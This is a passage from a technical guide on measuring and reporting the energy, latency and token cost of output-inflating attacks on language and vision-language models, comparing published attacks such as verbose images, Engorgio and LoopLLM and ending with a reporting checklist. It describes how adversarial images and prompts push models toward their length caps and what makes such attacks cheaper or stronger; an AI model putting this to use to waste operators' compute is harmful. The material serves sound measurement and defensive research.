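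The hardware usually costs more than the electricity it uses. For hardware that matches the throughput of one RTX PRO 6000, Yang and Armour give second-hand prices of $24,000 to $34,000 and annual electricity costs of $500 to $1,700 at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. If we assume, for illustration, that the hardware lasts four years, it costs several times as much per year as its electricity. Their figures cover only the accelerators, not the rest of the server or the cooling.

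The cost per token depends on traffic for the same reason. In 42 vLLM runs on H100 GPUs, *A Concurrency-Aware Methodology for LLM Infrastructure Cost Estimation* found that the effective cost of a million tokens varied by a factor of 17.5 to 36.3 on identical hardware, depending only on the request rate. A study that estimates the dollar cost of an attack should therefore report both the extra joules and the number of ordinary requests lost, and state the load for each.

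### Dividing one GPU's energy among its requests

An operator can't always replay traffic without the attack, and may have to estimate one request's energy from a reading that covers many. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) divides the energy used in a steady period by the number of output tokens generated in it, then multiplies by the average output length of a request. This works for comparing models. But if it is used to compare ordinary and adversarial requests in the same run, the energy multiplier will always equal the token multiplier, because the method assigns every output token the same energy.

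Token-proportional allocation splits the energy by each request's share of the tokens, so the multiplier depends heavily on how tokens are counted. Suppose an image takes up 1,000 input tokens and an attack lengthens the output from 50 tokens to 400 (invented figures). Counting only output tokens gives a multiplier of 8. Counting input and output tokens equally gives 1,400/1,050, or about 1.3. Weighting output tokens five times as heavily as input tokens, in line with some commercial prices, gives 2.4.

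Leave-one-out allocation assigns each request its marginal energy, which is the energy of the full group minus the energy of the group without that request. These amounts don't add up to the group's total energy, because removing any single request leaves most of the shared steps in place.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a group's energy among its requests so that the shares add up to the total. Each request's share is the energy it adds when it joins the group, averaged over every order in which the requests could join one at a time. For n requests, this requires measuring the energy of every non-empty subset, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 runs, or 255 for eight requests and about 4.3 billion for 32.

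Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving*, made all 255 measurements for each of 80 groups of eight requests, using four models and four kinds of prompt. They compared the Shapley values with a split that counts input and output tokens equally. On average, the token split charged 22% of the energy to the wrong requests under static batching and 23% under continuous batching. The error was about 5% for groups of short chat prompts on three of the models, but it reached 46% on a synthetic mix of long and short requests, which is closer to what an attack creates.

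Weighting output tokens more heavily doesn't solve the problem. The StepSplit study, which introduced the step formula above, reports the charges for one batch of eight requests to Qwen2.5-7B under static batching. The token-proportional charges below count each output token five times, and the leave-one-out charges are calculated from the study's figures.

| Request | Input and output tokens | Token-proportional (J) | Leave-one-out (J) | Shapley (J) |
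|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt, short answer | 4,157 and 124 | 356 | 75 | 127 |
| Longest answer | 987 and 413 | 228 | 70 | 357 |
| Short prompt, short answer | 204 and 67 | 40 | 4 | 29 |
| All eight requests | 8 requests | 1,324 | about 250 | 1,324 |

The token split assigns the longest answer 36% less energy than its Shapley share and adds the difference to the long prompt's share. An operator who bills or investigates by tokens could therefore underestimate the energy used by the long answers that output-inflating inputs produce. Leave-one-out accounts for less than a fifth of the energy.

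Luo and colleagues also found a shortcut that assigns each request the energy it adds itself and splits each step's shared energy evenly among the requests running in that step. Under static batching, this method needs only one run, a log of which requests were in each step, and a calibration of at most 18 minutes. Its total difference from the measured Shapley values was 0.4% to 4.3% of the batch's energy, compared with 13% to 61% for the token split. Under continuous batching, removing a request changes the steps that the others go through, so the method also simulates the scheduler.

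Under the same rule, the multiplier depends heavily on the batching method. Suppose eight requests run together on the H100, seven with 100 output tokens and one adversarial request with 1,000, and prefill is negligible. Under static batching, the adversarial request runs alone for its last 900 steps and is assigned all of their shared energy, which brings its total to about 2,420 joules. An ordinary request in a normal batch of eight is assigned about 35 joules, so the multiplier is 69. Under continuous batching with a queue of ordinary requests, seven others share every step, so the adversarial request is assigned about 354 joules and the multiplier is 10.

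A Shapley share is a request's fair portion of the total energy, which can differ greatly from the energy that an attack adds. It also depends on the other requests. When Luo and colleagues moved the same 32 requests from a batch of 32 to a batch of 256, the requests' shares fell to between 29% and 86% of their earlier values, with the largest drops for requests with long answers. The tests also don't establish how to divide the energy used by preemptions, because they fixed the output lengths and checked every run for evictions, so the replay comparison is safer for an attack that fills the cache.

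### Serving software and precision

The same model on the same GPU can use very different amounts of energy depending on the serving software and the workload. In *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025) compared vLLM with plain PyTorch on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. They measured energy use at various batch sizes and used the results to estimate the energy of real traffic. By their estimate, switching to vLLM saved 73% on BurstGPT, a record of chat requests, but only 38% on a record of coding requests. The chat requests averaged 257 input tokens and 35 output tokens, while the coding requests averaged 2,511 and 23.

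The difference suggests that vLLM saves more energy on generating output than on processing prompts. If so, it lowers c more than F in the formula, and an attack's energy multiplier would be smaller under vLLM than under plain PyTorch. Fernandez and colleagues didn't test adversarial inputs, but older attack papers often ran a model directly through a research library, so the multipliers they report may be larger than the same attacks would produce under vLLM.

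The effect of a software setting also depends on the GPU and the batch size. Compiling the PyTorch model in advance gave a 30% improvement on an A100, 13% on an RTX 6000 Ada and 2% on an A6000. Speculative decoding saved up to 29% of the energy in small batches but used 26% more at a batch size of 128. Continuous batching used more energy than static batching when batches were small, because of the scheduling work.

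Lower numerical precision has a steadier effect. Many models come in BF16, which stores each weight in 16 bits, and in FP8, which uses 8. Across 28 matched pairs, Yang and Armour found that FP8 versions used 0.73 times the energy on average, with almost the same benchmark scores. If FP8 saves about the same proportion of energy on prompts and outputs, much of that saving should cancel in a ratio measured on a full server. It may not cancel for a lone request, where reading the weights accounts for most of the energy used to generate output tokens. The experimenter should also recount the tokens at the new precision, since a perturbation optimised on one version of the weights might work less well on another.

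### Power limits, GPU models and multiple GPUs

A power limit affects prefill and decode differently because decode often draws less power than the limit allows. In the Blackwell study, a lone request drew about 420 watts per GPU, so limits of 500 and 600 watts had no effect. A limit of 400 watts reduced power without slowing output. At 300 watts, throughput fell by a factor of 3.1, and energy per token rose to 2.5 times its value at 400 watts.

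At four requests per second, the 300-watt limit had almost no effect on energy use, with 1,167 millijoules per token compared with 1,215 at 400 watts. Luo and colleagues call 300 watts the most efficient setting for this load, but their main experiment recorded 1,147 at the same request rate, so the 4% difference may be variation between runs. In *Rethinking the Energy Bill of Large Language Model Inference*, Ma argues that power limits miss the phase that dominates inference, and recommends locking the GPU's compute clock instead. Either control can change F and c by different amounts, so both inputs should be measured at the same setting, and that setting should be reported with the multiplier.

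Changing the GPU alters energy use in joules a lot but alters the ratios much less. Yang and Armour's configurations used between 0.5 and 2.2 times as much accelerator energy on three other platforms as on the RTX PRO 6000. The configurations ranked almost identically on all four platforms, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

Their reasoning tests come closer to measuring an inflation multiplier, because they compare short and long outputs from the same model. Turning reasoning on multiplied energy by 3.7 on average, with no detectable difference in the multiplier between three platforms. Each platform ran different models, so the test could have missed a modest effect. All these runs used a full server, and the platforms may differ more when handling a single request with a short answer.

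Splitting a model over several GPUs makes it faster but less energy-efficient. Fernandez and colleagues found that, with one request at a time, two GPUs cut latency by 40% and raised total energy by 29%, while four cut latency by 61% and raised energy by 55%. In the StepSplit study, using two or four H100s raised the shared energy of a step by 14% to 40% and the energy used for the same work by 18% to 40%. These ranges are similar, so most of the extra energy should cancel out in a multiplier. The latency and energy multipliers still need to be measured on the same number of GPUs.

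### Which factors cancel

A factor cancels out of the energy multiplier if, for both inputs, it changes the fixed energy of a request and the energy of each output token by the same proportion. The table applies when the experimenter keeps everything else the same.

| Factor | Size of the effect on energy | Does it cancel in the multiplier? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU model, on a full server | 0.5 to 2.2 times | Mostly |
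| FP8 instead of BF16 | About 0.73 times | Probably mostly on a full server, less for a lone request |
| Two or four GPUs instead of one | 18% to 55% more | Probably mostly |
| Average or marginal rate, same for both inputs | 5 to 17 times | Yes |
| Serving software | 38% to 73% less with vLLM | Partly, because the saving differs between prompts and outputs |
| Power limit | From no clear effect to 2.5 times | Only if it affects both phases equally |
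| Number of requests per step, same for both inputs | Up to 74 times per token | Only if prompt energy and cache growth are small |
| Different loads for the two inputs | 3.2 times in the Blackwell traffic test | No |
| Static or continuous batching | 69 or 10 in the example | No |
| Rule for dividing energy among requests | 1.3 to 8 in the picture example | No |

Reporting the settings for factors that don't cancel lets readers see that two multipliers differ, but it doesn't let them convert one into the other. An experimenter with time for only one extra measurement should repeat the comparison at a second load, using the same load for both inputs. If the multiplier changes, the paper should report both values and the number of running requests for each.

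## Averaging results and comparing published multipliers

After the runs, the experimenter has to summarize the measurements from all the inputs in a few numbers. In the verbose-images experiment, using a different type of average is alone enough to change the token multiplier from 7.9 to 16.7.

### Where the 7.87 comes from

Gao and colleagues report a headline multiplier of 7.87 for output length on MS-COCO. The multipliers for their four models are 31.8, 25.7, 2.2 and 7.1, which average 16.7. The headline figure is lower because it is the ratio of the average lengths. The four models averaged 32.0 tokens for the original photographs and 251.8 for the altered ones, and 251.8 / 32.0 is 7.87. The same method reproduces the paper's 8.56 for ImageNet.

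Applying four kinds of average to the MS-COCO results gives these multipliers.

| Average over the four models | Tokens | Latency | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the means | 7.9 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 10.6 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Median of the ratios | 16.4 | 13.4 | 13.2 |
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | 16.7 | 13.3 | 17.8 |

The ratio of the means is the factor by which the total grows if all four models caption the same number of photographs. It equals the average of the four multipliers, weighted by each model's share of the ordinary total. InstructBLIP produced half of the ordinary tokens, so its multiplier of 2.2 has half of the weight, while BLIP and BLIP-2 together have 15%. For energy, MiniGPT-4 has 65% of the weight, so the pooled multiplier of 6.2 mostly reflects that model. A service with different traffic needs different weights. If it sent 90% of its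 photographs to BLIP-2 and 10% to MiniGPT-4, the pooled token multiplier would be 18.9.

The arithmetic mean of the ratios is the multiplier to expect from a model picked at random. Models with short captions affect it most, and BLIP alone contributes nearly half of the 16.7. The mean also treats increases and decreases unequally. If an attack made one model's output four times as long and another's a quarter as long, the arithmetic mean would be 2.1, although the two changes are proportionally equal.

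The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four ratios, gives 1 in that case. It suits comparisons between attacks because the baseline cancels. Verbose images have a geometric mean of 10.6 and NICGSlowDown 6.3, so verbose images produced about 1.7 times as many tokens, regardless of the length of the ordinary captions. However, the geometric mean does not measure how much an attack increases total electricity use.

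With only four models, none of these averages is stable. Leaving out one model changes the 7.87 to between 5.8 (without BLIP) and 13.5 (without InstructBLIP), so the four separate multipliers are more informative than any summary of them.

The multipliers for the two photograph collections are also easy to misread. ImageNet has the higher length multiplier, 8.56, even though its altered photographs produced slightly shorter outputs, averaging 243 tokens against 252. Its multiplier is higher because the captions for its unaltered photographs were shorter by a larger proportion. Similarly, the pooled energy multiplier is higher on ImageNet (6.9 against 6.2), but the average energy per altered photograph is lower.

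### Spread across photographs

BLIP-2 generated an average of 227 tokens for the altered MS-COCO photographs, with a standard deviation of 171. The lengths fell into a short cluster and a long one, so outputs of about 227 tokens may have been unusual.

The earlier test of different length caps gives a rough estimate of the median multiplier. With a cap of 128 tokens, the average output was 61.6 tokens. At most 61.6 / 128, or 48%, of the outputs could have reached the cap, because a larger share would have raised the average above 61.6. If the photographs behaved the same way under the 512-token cap, more than half of the outputs were shorter than 128 tokens, so the median multiplier was below 15, compared with a mean of 25.7. The median may have been close to 1 if the two clusters were far apart.

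Attacks on text models show the same pattern. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On*, found that output lengths gathered either near the cap or at the short end, where the model gave brief replies such as "not understand". They published the share of outputs that reached the cap as well as the average length, which makes it possible to work out how long the other outputs were:

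average length below the cap = (overall average − share at the cap × cap) / (1 − share at the cap)

For the chat model Samantha at a temperature of 0.7, outputs averaged 406 tokens, and 23.8% reached the cap of 1,024. The rest averaged about 213 tokens, slightly below Samantha's average of 232 on ordinary prompts. The average of 406 therefore combines a minority of prompts that fully succeeded with a majority that had almost no effect.

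A standard deviation can also expose problems in the data. For lengths between zero and the cap, it can't exceed

√(average × (cap − average))

Under NICGSlowDown, MiniGPT-4's outputs averaged 232.8 tokens. With a cap of 512 tokens, the standard deviation can be at most 255, but the paper lists 264. Some outputs may have exceeded the stated cap, since one of the paper's sample outputs from MiniGPT-4 is labelled 552 tokens.

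BLIP-2 has the opposite problem, a standard deviation that looks too small. The earlier comparison of caps suggested that at least 37% of its outputs reached 512 tokens. If so, with an average of 227, the standard deviation must be at least 220, but the paper lists 171. Averaging the three runs for each photograph before calculating the spread would explain the lower figure. Gao and colleagues don't say whether they did this, but the length of every run would show whether they did.

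### Paired ratios and intervals

Each altered photograph can be paired with its original, so an experimenter can calculate one multiplier per photograph. Suppose a model generates 5, 10 and 20 tokens for three originals and 400, 10 and 400 tokens for their altered versions. The multipliers are 80, 1 and 20. Their arithmetic mean is about 34, their median is 20 and their geometric mean is about 12, while the ratio of the mean output lengths is about 23.

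The median ratio best describes a typical photograph, and the ratio of the means best describes the total across all photographs. The arithmetic mean of the paired ratios is the least useful, because it depends heavily on the photographs with the shortest ordinary captions. BLIP-2's ordinary captions averaged 8.8 tokens, with a standard deviation of 3.25. If the length of an altered photograph's caption doesn't depend on the length of its ordinary caption, that variation alone would put the mean of the paired ratios about 14% above the ratio of the means, at roughly 29 instead of 25.7. MiniGPT-4's ordinary answers had a standard deviation larger than their average, so the gap could be much bigger there.

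A single number can't describe results that fall into two clusters, so a paper should report the median along with the 10th and 90th percentiles of the paired ratios, the share of runs that hit the cap, and preferably a plot of all the output lengths.

Bootstrapping gives an interval for any of these statistics without assuming a bell curve:

1. From the 1,000 photographs, draw 1,000 at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
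2. Keep each photograph's original and altered runs together. Drawing runs separately would treat three runs of one photograph as three independent photographs and make the interval too narrow.
3. Calculate the multiplier for this sample.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Calculating a 95% interval for a multiplier requires the individual lengths, but the published averages and standard deviations are enough to approximate one. For BLIP-2, treating the original and altered lengths as independent gives an interval of about 24.4 to 27.0 around the multiplier of 25.7. With 50 photographs instead of 1,000, the interval would be about 20 to 32.

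Such an interval accounts only for chance variation in which photographs the experimenter picked. If the spread of BLIP-2's ordinary caption lengths was the same under caps of 128 and 512 tokens, the gap between their average lengths is more than six times what the choice of photographs would usually produce by chance, so something else changed between the tests. The interval is also far narrower than the range from 7.8 to 51 that comes from changing the cap. An interval of plus or minus 5% is therefore not good evidence that another laboratory would find a similar multiplier.

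### What the attacker spends

A multiplier does not include the time and energy used to make the adversarial input. Gao and colleagues measured both for one altered photograph for BLIP-2, stopping after different numbers of optimisation rounds. The last two columns are calculated from their figures, using 16.08 joules as the energy for an ordinary caption.

| Rounds | Output (tokens) | Energy to make the image (J) | Extra energy per use (J) | Uses until the extra energy equals the energy spent |
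|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 6,594 | 121 | 55 |
| 500 | 175 | 36,537 | 270 | 136 |
| 1,000 | 227 | 67,231 | 306 | 220 |

The attacker has to send the finished image about 220 times before it has wasted as much of the operator's energy as it took to make. Stopping after 100 rounds gives a much lower multiplier, but the image reaches that point in a quarter as many uses. The last 500 rounds used about 30,700 joules to add 36 joules per use, which takes about 850 uses to offset. An attack tuned for the highest multiplier therefore may not waste the most energy for a given effort.

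The break-even point depends on how the energy was measured. If the measuring code subtracted idle power, adding the same hypothetical 40 watts back to both making and using the image would lower the break-even point from 220 uses to about 140. In GPU time, it is about 58 uses, because making the image took 442 seconds and each use adds 7.6 seconds.

An attack can do harm even if making the image costs the attacker more than it costs the operator, because an attacker who wants to disrupt a service may not mind the expense. Gao and colleagues accept that one use costs less than making the image, but reason that an attacker would send many copies. The operator could look for those copies, because identical uploads are easy to recognise.

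Other attacks split the computation differently between attacker and operator. Dong and colleagues needed 165 seconds on an H100 to produce one Engorgio prompt for LLaMA-7B. They don't report the energy, but at 700 watts it would be about 115,000 joules. Li and colleagues list 347 seconds per prompt for their repetition attack on Llama3-8B, without naming the GPU. The attack in *VLMInferSlow* has no access to the model's internals, so it learns from the model's responses to many slightly different pictures. Those trial queries run on the operator's hardware, so a full account of the harm would include them, but no multiplier does.

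### Published attacks side by side

Three attacks have published enough detail for a comparison of their settings.

| | Verbose images | Engorgio | LoopLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 7.87 and 8.56 times | Roughly 2 to 13 times | Over 90% of the maximum length |
| Metric | Output tokens, seconds, joules | Tokens, including a 32-token prompt | Output tokens |
| Baseline | The same photograph, unaltered | 100 ordinary prompts, unrelated to the adversarial ones | The same 100 prompts without the added text |
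| Length cap | 512, with 128 to 1,024 also tested on BLIP-2 | 1,024 to 4,096, depending on the model | 1,024 to 8,192, depending on the model |
| Decoding | Nucleus sampling at temperature 1 | Sampling, at temperature 0.1 for chat models | Sampling, temperature not stated for the main results |
| Batch size | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Software | PyTorch and the LAVIS library | Hugging Face endpoint in a service test, otherwise not stated | Not stated |
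| Hardware | One A100 with 40 GB | A10 or A100 GPUs in the service test, otherwise not stated | Not stated |

The upper end of Engorgio's range comes from a single model, Samantha. With a cap of 4,096, Samantha averaged 3,952 tokens on Engorgio prompts and 314 on ordinary ones, a ratio of 12.6. Adding an instruction that encourages long answers raised the ratio to 12.8. With a cap of 1,024, Samantha's ratio was 4.1. The other chat models all had caps of 1,024 or less, and their highest ratio without the added instruction was 5.3. LLaMA-2-7B fell slightly below the lower end of the range, with a ratio of 1.25, because 69% of its ordinary outputs already reached the cap.

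LoopLLM's headline figure is a share of the cap, which avoids the problem of short baselines. Its abstract (Li and colleagues, AAAI conference proceedings, March 2026) compares "over 90% of the maximum output length" with 20% for earlier attacks. But the text of the paper gives "around 20%" as the success rate of LLMEffiChecker, an older attack that makes small changes to a prompt, and not as its output length. The improvement is real but smaller when both attacks are measured by share of the cap. The stronger version of LoopLLM averaged 88% and reached 90% on eight of twelve models, while LLMEffiChecker averaged 49%.

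The remaining attacks use still other measures.

| Attack | Published measure | Compared with | Obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLMInferSlow (2025) | Up to 128.47% more tokens | The original photograph | The figure is the highest of eight averages |
| LingoLoop (2025) | Up to 367 times as many tokens | The clean picture | The figure is a maximum, reached with relaxed length limits |
| An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words (2025) | 121.9, 87.2, 9.4 and 6.5 times as many tokens | The original picture | The highest ratios may reflect very short ordinary answers |
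| BenchOverflow (2026) | Shares of outputs over 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens | Ordinary conversation prompts | The prompts ask for long answers openly |
| ChronoPatch (2026) | Share of pictures whose output reaches the cap | The cap itself | The cap was 512 for one model and 1,024 for the others |

The first row shows that an "up to" figure can be well above the typical result. *VLMInferSlow* covers four models and two photograph collections, with average increases in output length ranging from 47% to 128%. The mean of these averages is 81%, a multiplier of 1.8, compared with 2.3 in the headline.

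Researchers often re-run an earlier attack beside their own. This should be the best comparison available because both attacks share a set-up, but that set-up can be unfavourable to the older attack. Dong and colleagues reported that Engorgio prompts reached the output-length cap on 60% of runs with Vicuna, a chat model. When Li and colleagues tried Engorgio on a version of Vicuna, 1% of inputs succeeded and the average output length rose only from 233 to 285 tokens.

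Li and colleagues suspect that Engorgio works for text completion but fails when a chat template surrounds the prompt. When they removed the templates, Engorgio succeeded on 74% of inputs for one model and 82% for another. But the sample Dong and colleagues print from their own Vicuna test includes a chat template, so templates can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also added the Engorgio text to the end of an ordinary question, whereas Dong and colleagues sent it as the entire user message. The two tests may also have used different sampling temperatures.

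Verbose images also did worse when other researchers tested them. Gao and colleagues found that images made for BLIP-2 lengthened BLIP's captions by 45% on MS-COCO. In *VLMInferSlow*, verbose images shortened BLIP's captions by 7% when tested without access to the model's internals. The choice of model used to make the images could explain the gap.

### Putting two headlines on one scale

Engorgio has a higher headline multiplier (13) than verbose images (7.87), but the two figures are different kinds of number. Converting them to the same kind takes several steps, and the ranking of the two attacks changes during the conversion.

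Comparing multipliers first requires averaging them the same way. The 7.87 is pooled across four models, while the 13 comes from a single model. Pooling Engorgio's seven chat models at their shared cap of 1,024 tokens gives an average of 946 tokens against a baseline of 288, a multiplier of 3.3.

Next, the counts should cover the same tokens. Engorgio's averages include the prompt. Its ordinary prompts are roughly as long as its adversarial ones, so subtracting 32 tokens from both averages is a fair approximation. This leaves 914 output tokens for adversarial prompts against 256 for ordinary ones, a ratio of 3.6, and reduces the effective cap on output to 992.

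The third step accounts for the baselines. Ordinary outputs averaged 32 tokens in the verbose images experiment and 256 in the Engorgio experiment. Dividing each cap by its baseline gives the largest multiplier possible in that experiment, which is 16.0 for verbose images and 3.9 for Engorgio.

| | Verbose images | Engorgio |
|---|---|---|
| Published headline | 7.87 | 13 |
| Pooled over models, output tokens only | 7.87 | 3.6 |
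| Largest possible multiplier | 16.0 | 3.9 |
| Output as a share of the cap | 49% | 92% |

Verbose images now look more than twice as strong as Engorgio when the attacks are compared by pooled multiplier. But Engorgio looks stronger by share of the cap reached, which is the better measure when baselines differ this much.

The last step is to account for decoding settings, which undoes the new ranking. Engorgio's chat results come from a temperature of 0.1, where the model nearly always picks the most probable token, while the verbose-images results come from a temperature of 1. Dong and colleagues repeated their test at higher temperatures on three of the seven models. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.7, the average output on those three fell from 96% of the effective cap to 55%, close to the 49% for verbose images. They didn't publish results at a temperature of 1. For verbose images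 on BLIP-2, switching to greedy search raised output from 44% of the cap to 63%.

The two attacks can therefore be measured on the same scale for output length, but the published data don't show which is stronger by that measure. One attack also requires access to the picture, while the other requires access to the prompt. Their energy use can't be compared because the Engorgio paper doesn't report joules, and its estimate of computing operations can't be used to calculate them without the batch size and the GPU.

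### Reporting checklist

1. Give every model's own multiplier and say how any average was calculated. Multipliers from 2.2 to 31.8 lie behind the 7.87.

2. Name the unit in the headline. The abstract of *VLMInferSlow* describes its 128.47% as an increase in "computational cost", but that is the rise in tokens. For the same model and photographs, energy rose by 115% and latency by 106%.

3. Say whether a percentage is an increase, a share or a difference in percentage points. Li and colleagues report that transfer to commercial models improved by around 40%. On DeepSeek-V3 this is the rise in success rate from 3% to 43%, while the outputs were 85% longer than those of the earlier attack.

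4. Count output tokens only, and check that none of the counts exceeds the cap. Engorgio's averages include 32 prompt tokens, and removing them raises Samantha's ratio at the higher cap from 12.6 to 13.9.

5. Print the cap and the temperature beside the multiplier. For StableLM, a change in temperature from 0.1 to 0.7 cut the average length on Engorgio prompts by half.

6. Report how many ordinary outputs reached the cap. On LLaMA-2-7B, Engorgio succeeded every time and still scored only 1.25.

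7. Include random noise as a control on every model. In *VLMInferSlow*, noise alone lengthened the captions of one model, GIT, by 43% on ImageNet. The attack's 94% on the same photographs is only 36% more than noise achieved.

8. Publish the length of every run, and define any standard deviation. Without the raw lengths, nobody can explain a standard deviation of 264 where the stated cap allows 255.

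9. Before comparing a new attack with an old one, reproduce one of the old attack's published results. Li and colleagues' test of Engorgio changed several conditions at once, so the drop in its success has no clear cause.

10. State the GPU, the software and the batch size even if the main result is a token count. Li and colleagues measured energy and time to show that both rise with output length, but without those details a reader can't convert their token counts into joules.
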